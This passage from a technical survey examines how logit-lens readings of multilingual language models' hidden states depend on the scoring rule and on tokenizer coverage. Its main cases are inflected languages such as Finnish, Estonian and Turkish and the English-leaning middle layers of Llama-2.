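|---|---|---|
| Starting tokens of one word | 60% | 10% |
| Starting tokens of all synonyms, including "bloom" | 64% | 10% |
| Only tokens with a probability of at least 10% | 51% | 0% |
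| All tokens in the script | 84% | 10% |
| Language of the top-ranked token | 100% | 0% |

All of them rank English first here, but they measure different things. The table omits scoring of the whole token sequence because that requires readings at more than one position.

#### Synonym lists

Dumas and colleagues replaced the single translation with a list, because a model can choose any of several correct words. For the concept of a shop, French has "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". They took their lists from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary organised by meaning, and added up the probabilities of the starting tokens of every word listed for a concept. This measures the probability of the concept in a language and doesn't depend on which word the researcher picked. It is the better choice when a prompt allows several correct words, as cloze prompts do.

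Longer lists also produce more overlap. "Boutique" is also an English word, and each additional synonym adds its own first letter. If a dictionary lists more synonyms for English than for Estonian, English gets more starting tokens and a small advantage. Dumas and colleagues rejected any pair of prompts in which the tracked words shared a token, across both concepts and all the languages involved. One experiment had 200 pairs of prompts, but these covered only 41 concepts on one side and 38 on the other. They had started from 200 words for drawable things, taken from a list of basic English, which favours concrete objects with simple English names. The German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, has no obvious English word to plot on the English curve, and Dumas and colleagues give it as an example of what they did not study.

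#### A minimum probability

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same dataset to follow 13 languages at once. It applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce the accidental matches that come with so many word lists.

A threshold removes small, accidental matches, which is useful for deciding whether a language appears at all, but it also removes weak signals that are real. If it applies to single tokens, it cuts the Chinese figure in the worked example from 10 per cent to zero, because 花 has only 8 per cent. If it applies to each language's total, Chinese just passes. Either kind of threshold can make a gradual rise look sudden on a plot, and the layer where a language seems to appear will depend on the value chosen. Researchers comparing the shapes of curves are better off without a threshold, or should at least try several values.

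The threshold does not help with shared tokens either. If 花 had a probability of 40 per cent, it would pass the threshold for both Chinese and Japanese. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap probably remains between these two languages, and between French and English, though they consider it minimal. The overlap matters because they found that Japanese words get some probability when a model translates from English into Chinese.

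#### Scoring the whole word

Some words cannot be told apart by their first token. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, which compares Japanese with Chinese, gives the example of "principle", written 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in simplified Chinese, with the same first character. Its 166 items come from a database of Japanese and Chinese vocabulary, and the two words in each pair differ in at least one character. Because they can still start with the same character, the study scores the complete sequence of tokens.

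The procedure divides the word into tokens with the model's own tokenizer. It takes the probability of the first token at the chosen layer, appends that token to the prompt, and reads the probability of the second token at the same layer. It continues to the end of the word and multiplies the results:

Pⱼ(w) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a layer assigns 原 a probability of 40 per cent and, after 原, assigns 50 per cent to 則 and 10 per cent to 则. The Japanese word 原則 then scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, and the Chinese word 原则 scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 per cent. Counting only the first token would give both languages 40 per cent.

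Whole-word scoring also solves the problem of "f" and E8, because a beginning counts only if the right continuation follows. But it favours English, because the product gets smaller with every token and English words usually need fewer tokens than words in other languages. A word of four tokens with 50 per cent each scores about 6 per cent, while a single-token word with 50 per cent scores 50 per cent. The rule also scores only one way of dividing the word, so it would miss the 21 per cent that "flower" with a leading space has in the worked example.

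The second probability also comes from a different hidden state, because the researcher has to give the model the first token before reading it. If that token is "nu" from "nuage", the text now shows that the answer is in French, which can affect the middle layer's next hidden state. The product of the probabilities measures how well a layer predicts a French word as it is written out, rather than what one hidden state contained before the answer began. The first-token count is therefore preferable when the words are short and have distinct beginnings, and whole-word scoring is better otherwise.

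Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, extended the method to whole answers in multiple-choice tests, one of which covers 122 languages. They adjusted each answer's score for length, then reported the logarithm of the ratio of the score in the question's language to the score for the same answer in English. A value above zero means that the layer favours the question's language.

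Answers of more than one token have to be adjusted for length, but the adjustment can distort the result. One common method multiplies the probabilities of an answer's n tokens and takes the nth root of the product. Suppose a word has four tokens. The first has a probability of 10 per cent, and the other three have 95 per cent each because the ending is almost certain once the word has begun. The product is about 9 per cent, but its fourth root is about 54 per cent, which makes an unlikely word look likely.

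Like rescaling, the ratio doesn't show how large the probabilities are, since it is the same for 60 and 10 per cent as for 0.6 and 0.1. In the tests that Lim and colleagues used, the model also has to answer with a letter such as "A", so the full text of an answer is not what it would normally write next. If the prompt lists the answers in the original language, the model may also tend to repeat them, which could raise their score relative to the English versions. The method is still one of the few that work for answers longer than a word, and it is better suited to comparing models or languages than to measuring how much probability a language has.

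#### Counting by script

All the rules so far require knowing the correct word, which is rarely possible for longer texts. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied models that write out intermediate steps before they answer and sometimes switch languages while doing so. Because any number of words could come next in such a text, they assigned the top-ranked token at each layer to a script, such as Latin or Han (Chinese characters). They argue that shared tokens make languages hard to separate, whereas the Unicode standard separates scripts cleanly.

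*Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) adds up the probability of all Korean tokens at each layer. It compares versions of Qwen models that differ in their training data, using two sets of test questions. In its late layers, the version with mixed training data had some probability on Korean tokens for the first set but almost none for the second, where it also wrote less Korean. According to the paper, this parallel does not show that the model reasons internally in any particular language.

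Korean is well suited to this method because hardly any other language uses its script. Latin script covers English, French, Vietnamese and hundreds of other languages, and Han characters appear in both Chinese and Japanese. One model that Wang and colleagues tested mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese in its written steps when given Arabic prompts. A count by script would group the Arabic and Persian together.

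The method also does not test whether the model has processed the meaning of the prompt. In the worked example, Latin script gets 84 per cent of the probability, including 11 per cent for unrelated tokens, and a layer that produced only fragments could get the same figure. Early layers add another problem because they spread the probability almost evenly across the vocabulary. If 80 per cent of the vocabulary's tokens were in Latin letters, an even spread would give Latin script 80 per cent, while a single word would get close to zero. A script's figure should therefore be compared with that script's share of the vocabulary, or with the same model's figures on other prompts.

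Counting tokens by script can pick up a preference for a language that is not tied to one word. When Wendler and colleagues mapped the tokens and hidden states in Llama-2-70B, the English tokens formed one group and the Chinese tokens another. They took this to suggest that a hidden state can favour an entire language as well as the correct word in it. Counting only "flower" and 花 would miss most of that effect.

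#### Identifying the language of decoded words

A researcher can separate languages that share a script by running a language-identification program on the decoded text. *LinguaMap* takes the top-ranked token at each position, joins the tokens into words and averages the program's estimates for each layer. It uses whole words because many tokens occur in several languages.

Such programs compare the letters of a word with typical patterns for each language. They are more reliable on long passages than on single words, and none could reliably identify the language of "piano" or "animal". Their estimates always add up to 100 per cent, so they assign a language even to a meaningless fragment from an early layer. The method uses only the top-ranked token, so it ignores the 10 per cent for Chinese in the worked example. It is reasonable for following a long answer through the layers, especially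 in French or Spanish, which a count by script can't distinguish from English. For a one-word answer, a list of starting tokens is more precise.

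## Inflected languages and words the vocabulary does not hold

A Finnish noun has about fifteen cases in the singular and most of those in the plural too, so a list of starting tokens for the dictionary form, such as "kukka", can easily miss the form a sentence requires. Most of these forms also have no token of their own, which is probably a bigger problem.

### Two Finnish nouns

The Finnish word "kirja" ("book") changes little when inflected. It becomes "kirjan" in "the cover of the book" and "kirjoja" in "she reads books", so all three forms begin with "kirj". "Vesi" ("water") becomes "veden" in "the surface of the water" and "vettä" in "she drinks water", so its three forms share only the opening "ve".

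A researcher who lists only tokens that begin the dictionary form misses little with "kirja". The token "kirja" can also begin "kirjan", and "kirj" can begin "kirjoja", although the list would leave out a token such as "kirjo". For "vesi", the same method gives "v", "ve", "ves" and "vesi", but "ves" and "vesi" can't begin "veden" or "vettä".

Suppose a Finnish prompt ends with the words for "the thirsty child drank a glass of", and the next word should be "vettä". Tokenizers divide Finnish words in different ways, so the tokens and probabilities in this middle-layer reading are invented.

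| Token | Probability | Finnish words it can begin |
|---|---|---|
| "v" | 3% | Every word that starts with v |
| "ve" | 12% | All forms of "vesi", but also "veri" (blood) and "vene" (boat) |
| "vesi" | 4% | "vesi" and compounds such as "vesipullo" (water bottle) |
| "ved" | 2% | "veden", but also "vedän" ("I pull") |
| "vett" | 9% | "vettä" |
| "water" | 40% | None |
| Everything else | 30% | Not relevant here |

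English gets 40 per cent whatever the researcher decides about Finnish. The Finnish figure depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule for Finnish | Language probability |
|---|---|
| Dictionary form, all beginnings | 19% |
| Dictionary form, without "v" and "ve" | 4% |
| All forms, all beginnings | 30% |
| All forms, without "v" and "ve" | 15% |

Counting only the dictionary form misses the 11 points on "ved" and "vett", although "vett" begins the exact word the sentence needs. Accepting every beginning adds 15 points from "v" and "ve", but, as with the "f" of "flower", we can't tell how many of them belong to the right word. These two tokens may not even be Finnish, since "ve" also begins the English words "very" and "vegetable".

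The researcher can narrow the range by checking in a large Finnish text how often words that start with the token "ve" are forms of "vesi". If a quarter were, "ve" would contribute 3 points instead of 12. But that share would be an average over all contexts, and the true share after "drank a glass of" is surely higher.

Longer fragments cause a milder version of the same problem. "Kirj" begins "kirje" (a letter in the post), "kirjasto" (library) and "kirjoittaa" (to write). A high probability for "kirj" is therefore good evidence of Finnish and of a meaning related to books or writing, but weaker evidence for the word "kirja".

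### Why a missing token can look like English

A complete list of forms does not solve the bigger problem, which is in the unembedding matrix. The token "water" nearly always relates to water, so training can align its row with that one concept. "Ve" begins hundreds of Finnish words, and its row has to produce a high score whenever any of them comes next, so it can't align closely with all their concepts at once.

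A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that each concept has its own direction in the hidden state, at right angles to the others, and that all rows of the unembedding matrix have the same length L. The row of a whole-word token points along its concept. The row of a fragment that begins n equally common words points equally along n concepts, so its component along each is L/√n. If a hidden state encodes one concept with strength s, and no language, the scores are

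z(whole word) = sL

z(fragment) = sL / √n

With s = 2 and L = 3, "water" scores 6. A fragment that begins three words scores 3.5, and one that begins a hundred words scores 0.6. After the softmax, "water" is about 13 times as probable as the first fragment and about 220 times as probable as the second. The Chinese word 水 ("water") also scores 6 if it has its own token and an equally well aligned row. The same hidden state would therefore look evenly divided in a comparison of English with Chinese, but overwhelmingly English in a comparison of English with Finnish.

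The Finnish curve would then rise only after later layers had added spelling information, such as a component that makes "ve" more likely as the next token. On a plot, the model would appear to work in English and switch to Finnish at the end.

This argument rests on simplified assumptions, not an experiment. Concepts in a real model are not all at right angles, and a middle layer may already contain some information about spelling. Missing tokens could also change the model's processing, not just the lens's reading of it. Wendler and colleagues favour this second view, suggesting that splitting words into more tokens pushes the hidden states through a region biased towards English. Either a model that passes through this region or a lens that fails to detect Finnish could produce the same two curves.

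The tokenizer splits rare English words too, so a researcher could test the argument by running the usual prompts with English answers of two or three tokens. If the English curve stays low in the middle layers for these words, missing tokens are enough to hide a language from the lens, because nobody would conclude that the model had stopped working in English. If the curve rises as high as it does for whole-word tokens, that would count against the argument. The split words would have to be as familiar to the model as the others, which is difficult because tokenizers give whole tokens to common words.

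The template lens, which builds a vector for a whole word from passages that lead up to it, provides a second test. If the template for "vesi" matched the middle layers well while the logit lens gave only "water", the likely reason would be that the vocabulary has no token for the Finnish word. A good match would still not prove that those layers favour Finnish, so the researcher would also need to test an English template and compare the two.

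### Single-token shares in the Llama-2 study

The words that Wendler and colleagues used for their repetition prompts differ greatly in how many of them Llama-2's vocabulary holds whole:

| Language | Words | Single-token words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 132 | 132 | 100% |
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
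| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |

The researchers picked the English and Chinese words because they were single tokens, so the first two rows don't measure how well the vocabulary covers either language. The shares for the other four languages are more informative because those words are translations. The French share is probably still too low for French as a whole, because the filter for shared beginnings removed words that have a good chance of being single tokens. English text alone may be enough to give those words their own tokens.

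The Russian tests therefore compare an English word that is always a single token with a Russian word that is usually split into several tokens. This difference alone could lower the Russian curve in the middle layers, for the reason given above.

The repetition prompts provide some further evidence for this. The French, German and Russian words rise in probability earlier than they do in the other tasks, but English still rises first. In Chinese, the correct word rises together with English or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when a language has its own tokens available. But Chinese also differs from the other three languages in its script and its share of Llama-2's training data, and four languages are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

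Missing tokens can't fully explain the English readings. On the Chinese translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts, English leads in the middle layers even though every correct Chinese answer is a single token.

### The Estonian exception

Estonian is a close relative of Finnish, with fourteen cases and frequent stem changes. On the repetition prompts, Wendler and colleagues found that Estonian behaved most like Chinese, and its probability overtook that of English in the middle layers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if whole-word tokens shortened the detour. Estonian should then have the longest detour of all, because only one of its 99 words is a single token. They ran the Estonian tests only on Llama-2-7B.

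One possible reason is that the model recognises few Estonian words. It could then copy the pieces from the prompt without representing their meaning, leaving the lens no concept to decode as an English word. The translation results only partly fit this explanation. Llama-2-7B translated into Estonian much less successfully than into the other languages, but its middle layers still favoured the correct English word before the last layers switched to Estonian.

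A researcher could check this explanation with the existing Estonian words. They would separate the words the model can translate into English from those it can't, then plot each group's repetition curves. If English rises first for the translatable words and stays low for the rest, unfamiliarity explains the result. If Estonian leads in both groups, the idea that whole-word tokens shorten the detour is hard to maintain.

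In the failed fill-in-the-blank test, the correct Estonian word had slightly more than zero probability in the middle layers, where the lens decoded English. The model may have come close to predicting the word there and then moved away from it. A more mundane explanation is that the small increase came from a little probability on a short word beginning like "k" or "ma".

These prompts mostly ask for dictionary forms, so the Estonian results bear on missing tokens and hardly at all on inflection.

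### Coverage by script

The gaps between tokenizers can be much larger than those between languages in Llama-2. Meister, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *LangMAP*, counted the vocabulary entries written entirely in a given script, leaving out special tokens and single bytes. For Devanagari, the script of Hindi, their eleven tokenizers ranged from 3 entries to 16,189. The same tokenizers had between about 24,000 and 141,000 entries made up of letters of the German alphabet. Six of them illustrate how little the size of a vocabulary reveals about its coverage:

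| Tokenizer | All entries | Devanagari | Arabic script | Tamil script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 | 49,152 | 16 | 79 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,936 | 67 | 4,008 | 28 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 958 | 3,729 | 3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 131,072 | 1,530 | 9,350 | 525 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,144 | 13,684 | 8,408 | 3,850 |
| BLOOM-3b | 250,880 | 16,189 | 20,587 | 6,194 |

Most entries are pieces of words, so these figures are only an upper limit on the number of whole words. Only one of the 67 Devanagari entries in Qwen2.5 is longer than one character. A plot of Hindi probabilities for Qwen2.5 would therefore consist almost entirely of first letters, while a plot for Gemma 3 could include many whole words. If English led Hindi by more in Qwen2.5 than in Gemma 3, the difference in vocabulary would be the first explanation to consider.

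Meister and colleagues found 845 Devanagari entries longer than one character in Llama 3's vocabulary, so the remark by Gurgurov and colleagues that the model splits Devanagari into bytes also needs qualifying. The tokenizer cut about 37 per cent of Hindi words, weighted by frequency, at every character and left larger pieces in the rest. Hindi readings from Llama 3 are therefore likely to be fragmented for many words, but not for all.

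The vocabulary can also hold a token that matches part of a word but is not used to write it. The German word "Rathaus" ("city hall") consists of "Rat" and "Haus". Most of these tokenizers build words by merging neighbouring pieces in a fixed order learned from training text. In a tokenizer that learned mostly from English, the merge of "t" and "h" into "th" comes early. Meister and colleagues point out that this makes the division into "Rat" and "haus" impossible, even if the vocabulary holds both. The counting rule would still list "Rat" as a starting token of "Rathaus", although the model would hardly ever have seen the word begin that way.

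Running the tokenizer on the words is therefore a better way to measure coverage than looking them up in the vocabulary. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) defines two such measures. The lemma single-token rate is the share of dictionary forms that the tokenizer keeps as one token when each is given on its own. The lemma boundary hit rate is the share of inflected words in which a token ends exactly where the dictionary form ends. For example, "kitaplarımızda" ("in our books") consists of "kitap" (book), "lar" (plural), "ımız" (our) and "da" (in), so it counts as a hit if a token ends after "kitap".

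Each measure misses something when the goal is to read out a first token. A tokenizer that splits the word into "ki", "tap", "lar", "ımız" and "da" scores a boundary hit because "tap" ends where the stem does, but the first token is the uninformative "ki". The single-token rate uses the dictionary form, so it misses stem changes. "Kitap" becomes "kitabı" when it is the object of a sentence ("she read the book"), and a token for "kitap" can't begin "kitabı". A more useful measure for the logit lens would be the share of words, in the forms the prompts require, whose first token is at least as long as the stem.

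### Readings in the wrong script

A middle layer can also favour the right word but spell it in a script that the count leaves out. Gurgurov and colleagues had Llama-2-13B write the Malayalam word for "tiger", which sounds like "kaduva", in Devanagari. From about layer 20 of 40, the lens decoded the Latin pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" at successive steps, before Devanagari characters replaced them. With Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over 130 examples, they found such romanised pieces in the upper layers for all five target scripts (Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek).

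A researcher who lists only Devanagari tokens would miss these pieces, and the curve for the word would stay low even though the layer already gave them probability. Some of that probability could also be counted toward the wrong language. The Hindi word नाम ("name") is "naam" in Latin letters. Both "naam" and "name" begin with "n" and "na", so the counting rule would treat a romanised Hindi reading as English. A count by script would also treat it as English.

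A third list of romanised spellings, plotted as its own curve, would show how often this happens. The list needs several spellings per word, since people write both "naam" and "nam", and it should leave out words whose romanised form begins like the English translation.

The problem may be smaller for ordinary prompts than for transliteration, where the model must preserve a word's sound. Gurgurov and colleagues found romanised pieces more often than Saji and colleagues had earlier reported for translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank prompts. The averages cover only the last ten layers, so they don't show whether romanised pieces compete with English words in earlier layers.

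### Putting split words back together

Missing tokens affect how the model reads the prompt, as well as its answer. When the vocabulary has no single token for a word in the prompt, the model has to assemble the word from pieces before it can use its meaning.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, examined this in small models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained replacement for part of the network that breaks the computation into separate features, so researchers can follow how one feature contributes to another. In models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, the layers up to layer 3 used much of their capacity to reassemble Arabic words, even though the tokenizer had been trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages. Splitting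 a word also weakened its links to the groups of features that mattered most for the answer.

When the researchers trained a model further on one of its weaker languages, the changed features contributed more to assembling tokens in the early layers. This supports the idea that assembly limits performance, but the further training also changed other things, especially in the last layers. The study used only one method for building tokenizers, and larger models may need a smaller share of their layers for assembly.

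Assembly complicates comparisons between layers. If the meaning of an Arabic word becomes available a few layers later than that of an English word, every curve for the Arabic prompts may shift to the right. A researcher could mistake this delay for a longer detour through English. It is safer to measure the number of layers between the rise of English and the switch to the target language than the layer of the switch alone, because a delay at the start shifts both points.

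### Finnish and Turkish without counting tokens

Some methods compare hidden states directly, without relying on output tokens. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) applied five of them to English and Finnish in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. Their results show how much the two languages share in the middle layers. The paper does not apply the logit lens or read out Finnish stems, so it doesn't show which language's words those layers favour.

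Leino and Tiedemann trained four models from scratch, each with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, on 200 billion tokens of text that was 80 per cent English and 20 per cent Finnish. Sentences paired with their translations made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the text, depending on the model. To keep the type of text similar, 5 per cent of every model's training data came from the same translation collections. The tokenizer learned its 50,280 entries from a balanced mix of the two languages, which should cover Finnish better than a mostly English vocabulary would, but Finnish nouns have so many forms that equal amounts of text may not give the two languages equal numbers of whole words in the vocabulary.

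All four models, including the one without paired translations, developed structure shared between languages in their middle layers. The clearest evidence came from a correlation analysis of 20,000 translated sentence pairs. The analysis measures how closely the English and Finnish states vary together, even if one set is a rotated or stretched version of the other. The score stayed close to 0.7 through the middle layers, well above the scores for shuffled pairs and for an untrained model. In layers 14 and 15, nearly 60 per cent of the neurons hardly distinguished between English and Finnish.

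A simpler measure, the angle between the model's states for a sentence and its translation, was unreliable. The angle was smaller for translations than for random pairs even before the model was trained. Leino and Tiedemann suspect that names and other tokens common to both languages may be responsible.

In the last experiment, they added the average difference between Finnish and English states to every layer while the model continued an English story, and the output switched to Finnish. For the model trained without paired translations, another language model rated the fluency of this output at 3.71 out of 4, against 3.82 when the story was in Finnish from the start. Coherence fell further, from 2.90 to 2.32. It fell almost as much in the model trained with 5 per cent paired text, from 3.03 to 2.46, so the translations did not make the switch smoother by the end of training. Paired translations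 did seem to help during roughly the first fifth of training, and they slightly reduced the number of neurons specific to one language.

These results make it risky to conclude from a low Finnish reading that Finnish plays no part in the middle layers. They also don't rule out a bias towards English, since two languages can share a region that lies nearer to English words. Four of the methods average over tokens or sentences, so they can't show whether a particular state encodes "vesi" or "veri". Leino and Tiedemann note that they tested one language pair and fairly small models, and that the supposedly single-language text may have contained some translations. Their models would suit the logit lens, because the training mix is known and the vocabulary does not favour English by design.

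Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of each layer to identify a word's dictionary form and, separately, its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The study covered 25 models and six languages, including Turkish. When the tokenizer had split a word, the classifiers used the state at its last piece, where earlier work suggests the meaning of the whole word collects.

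In Turkish, the classifiers' accuracy for the dictionary form fell from 0.95 in the early layers to 0.25 in the late ones, the steepest drop of the six languages. In Russian and Chinese, it stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers. Accuracy for Turkish inflection was around 0.8 to 0.9 in all layers.

The lower accuracy for dictionary forms in later layers may have causes other than the model losing the Turkish stem and keeping the ending. There are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from, and rare words caused most of the errors, which affects Turkish more than the other languages. Li and Subramani also trained classifiers on arbitrary labels, and these did about as well as the ones for dictionary forms, so the high early accuracy may have come from recognising the written form, with little knowledge of what "kitap" and "kitabı" have in common. The classifiers also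 concern a word that the model has already read, while the language probability concerns the next one. Some decline with depth is to be expected as the model moves from processing the current word to predicting the next.

### A procedure for inflected languages

A study of Finnish or Turkish should first report coverage for each language, including English: the number of words, the share that the tokenizer keeps as a single token in the form the prompt requires, and the average number of tokens per word. For languages in non-Latin scripts, it should also give the number of vocabulary entries in that script, so that readers can see, for instance, that a result for Hindi in Qwen2.5 is based on single characters.

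The next step is to match English and non-English words on token count. Choosing only whole-word tokens works for Chinese, but with Llama-2's tokenizer it would leave only one Estonian word. For Estonian, the researcher therefore has to choose English words that split into as many tokens as the Estonian ones. The matched words should also be similarly common in their languages, so that a rare English word is not compared with an everyday Estonian one.

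A researcher could run a quick version of this within one language, using the French and German words in the Llama-2 study. They would compare the English lead on the 31 French single-token words with the lead on the other 25, and do the same for the 45 German single-token words and the other 59. The samples are small, so only a large difference would stand out from chance. If the lead had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across words, the two French groups would have to differ by about 16 points and the German groups by about 12.

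The count should pool the inflected forms of a word. Altinok has published a Turkish collection that lists each word form with its dictionary form and endings, and the same format would suit a list of starting tokens. If the grammar of the prompt allows only one form, a second count for that form would show whether the ending, as well as the stem, is already fixed at that layer. As with single letters and bytes, the count is worth repeating without the shortest beginnings. In the "vettä" example, English leads whether or not "v" and "ve" are counted. If its lead depended on leaving them out, it would be too fragile to support a conclusion.

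The last step is to compare the model with one whose vocabulary covers the language. One example is Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama-2 with an enlarged Chinese vocabulary and further training on Chinese text. A difference between these two models could come from the new tokens or from the further training.

An experiment by Meister and colleagues comes closer to separating them. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B further on Finnish, with and without 16,000 added Finnish tokens, for the same number of steps. On a test of whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, the copy with new tokens scored 91.3 per cent and the copy without them 87.3. In Turkish the scores were 86.0 and 83.9. Dividing words differently with the existing tokens did not help in either language, and in Hungarian the new tokens made no clear difference.

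Meister and colleagues did not look at the middle layers, but a researcher could apply the logit lens to such a pair of models. In the extended model, some Finnish words would have gained a whole token, while others would still be split into pieces. If the Finnish curve rose earlier only for the words that had gained a token, the low readings in the original model would have been due to its vocabulary. However, a researcher would need to intervene on the hidden states to find out whether the new tokens had changed the model's processing or only made it readable.

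## What the curves show in models trained mostly on English

Wendler and colleagues ran the same prompts through all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. English made up 89.7 per cent of the models' training text. The researchers based their main results on single-token Chinese answers, which avoid most of the trouble with split words. Much of the later work on latent languages starts from these 2024 results.

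### Three phases in Llama-2

On the translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts, the curves have the same shape in all three models. Neither the Chinese word nor its English translation gets noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of English rises sharply and then declines, while that of Chinese grows slowly. Chinese eventually overtakes English and jumps in the last five layers. With French, German and Russian answers, English also comes first and the target language last.

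For translation into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues divide the 80 layers of the 70B model into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language with the most probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of one to two bits is equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among two to four tokens. The readings therefore go from almost no preference to a fairly definite preference for the correct English word around the middle of the network. Entropy rises slightly again when the probability moves from the English word to the Chinese one, as we would expect while the two words share it.

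Wendler and colleagues left the source language of the translation prompts out of their plots because its word, such as "fleur", had zero probability throughout. The Chinese fill-in-the-blank prompts contain only Chinese, yet English is still the most probable language in the middle layers. Both results count against the idea that Llama-2 works in the language of the prompt, at least from the middle of the network onwards, since the lens reveals little about the first half.

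The exception is repetition in Chinese, where the Chinese word rises at least as fast as the English one, perhaps because it has its own token. In French, German and Russian, the English word still rises first, which is odd because the task requires no translation. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the examples before it can recognise the task as copying, and that this understanding happens in layers that lean towards English.

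All these curves are averages, which could combine one group of prompts that goes directly to Chinese with another that stays in English. Wendler and colleagues traced individual prompts on their map of tokens and hidden states, drawn for German-to-Chinese translation in the 70B model. The more probability the lens gives a token, the closer the map places the hidden state to it. The paths of individual prompts pass through the group of English tokens before reaching the Chinese group. The map inherits any bias in the lens because it uses the lens's probabilities, but it does show that the detour through English occurs within single prompts.

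### Token energy

The language curves depend only on the part of the hidden state that affects the token scores. Wendler and colleagues introduced token energy to measure how large that part is. It is based on the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

E(h)² = (mean of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t) / (mean of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens s and t)

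Here h is the hidden state and uₜ is the unembedding row of token t. The top of the fraction measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the token vectors, and the bottom measures how closely the token vectors line up with each other. A token energy of 100 per cent means the state points towards the token vectors as much as a typical token vector does. At zero, the state is at right angles to all of them, so the lens gives every token the same probability.

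In the invented model with three tokens, the state before layer 1, (0, 0, 5), has a token energy of zero. The state after layer 1, (7, 1, 5), has a token energy of 81 per cent. If its third entry were 34 instead of 5, the energy would drop to 20 per cent, but "flower" would still rank first.

In Llama-2-70B, token energy stays at around 20 per cent until layer 70, then rises to 30 per cent just as Chinese becomes dominant. The lengths of the vectors explain why the readings in layers 41 to 70 are so definite even though so little of the state points towards the tokens. Hidden states in this model have a length of about 90 and token vectors a length of about 1.5, so a token's score is roughly 137 times the cosine between the two vectors. A cosine of only 0.1 gives a score of 13.7, which would give that token about 97 per cent of the probability if all the other tokens scored zero.

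A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 1 per cent of the hidden state's squared length. A confident prediction of "flower" can therefore depend on a very small part of the state, while the remainder can carry information about the rest of the prompt or the language of the answer.

### From English words to concepts near English

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle-layer states carry a concept, along with context and the target language. In their account, these states lie near all the words for that concept, with English nearest because the model saw so much English in training. The last layers discard whatever the next token does not need, which would explain why token energy rises at the end. The researchers prefer this account to saying that the model translates into English, as the curves seem to suggest, because so much of the hidden state points away from the token vectors.

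The low token energy doesn't prove this conclusion. A model that literally translated "fleur" into "flower" would still have to store the fact that the answer should be in Chinese, along with other information about the prompt. Storing this information could lower the token energy just as much as an abstract concept would.

Token energy in the last layers is also a problem for the argument. It reaches only 30 per cent there, although the model is about to write 花 and the state clearly encodes a Chinese word. It is hard to see, then, why a state with 20 per cent could not encode an English word.

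It would also help to know the token energy of a random direction. In 8,192 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.011 with any given token vector. If two token vectors typically have a cosine of 0.055 with each other, a random direction has a token energy of 20 per cent, the same as the middle layers. If the typical cosine between token vectors is 0.02, a random direction has a token energy of 55 per cent, and the middle layers are far below that. The unembedding matrix is public, so the random baseline is easy to calculate.

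The repetition prompts are better evidence that the model represents concepts. A model doesn't need to translate a French word into English and back to copy it, but it may well represent the word's meaning, which the lens would decode as English. This is not conclusive either, because a model could also translate every word even when the task doesn't require it.

The slow rise of Chinese while English still leads also fits the idea that the model uses concepts, because a state that encodes an idea can favour both words at once. However, the average over 353 prompts would also rise slowly if each prompt switched abruptly from English to Chinese at a different layer. Plotting each prompt separately would show which explanation is right.

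The concept account does not easily explain why "fleur" gets no probability when 花 gets some, since the middle layers should lie near all the words for a flower. The hidden state may already favor the target language, and softmax reduces low scores to almost nothing. The literal translation account needs no such explanation, because the French word is only the input.

The evidence for concepts therefore comes mainly from the repetition curves, although these curves could also arise if the model translates words by default.

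### Readings from running text

The answer to a single-word prompt is nearly always a noun, so these prompts can't show what happens with words like "the" or "of". Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They used four models, listed here with the number of main training languages they give for each: Gemma-2-27b (1), Mixtral-8x22B (5), Llama-3.1-70B (8) and Aya-23-35B (23). Aya is a comparison, because its developers trained it to be multilingual.

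Each model completed 720 sentence openings, ten for each of 72 target words. Llama continued the French prompt "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the") with text about water, a calm lake and the sun. The lens showed English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" before the French ones, but not for "du" or "le".

To count such cases, Schut and colleagues collected the English words that the lens decoded as the model produced each word. GPT-4o then picked the closest match and rated it from 1 to 5. They counted a word as going through English if its match was rated 4 or 5, meaning a close synonym or an exact translation. They checked 100 ratings by hand.

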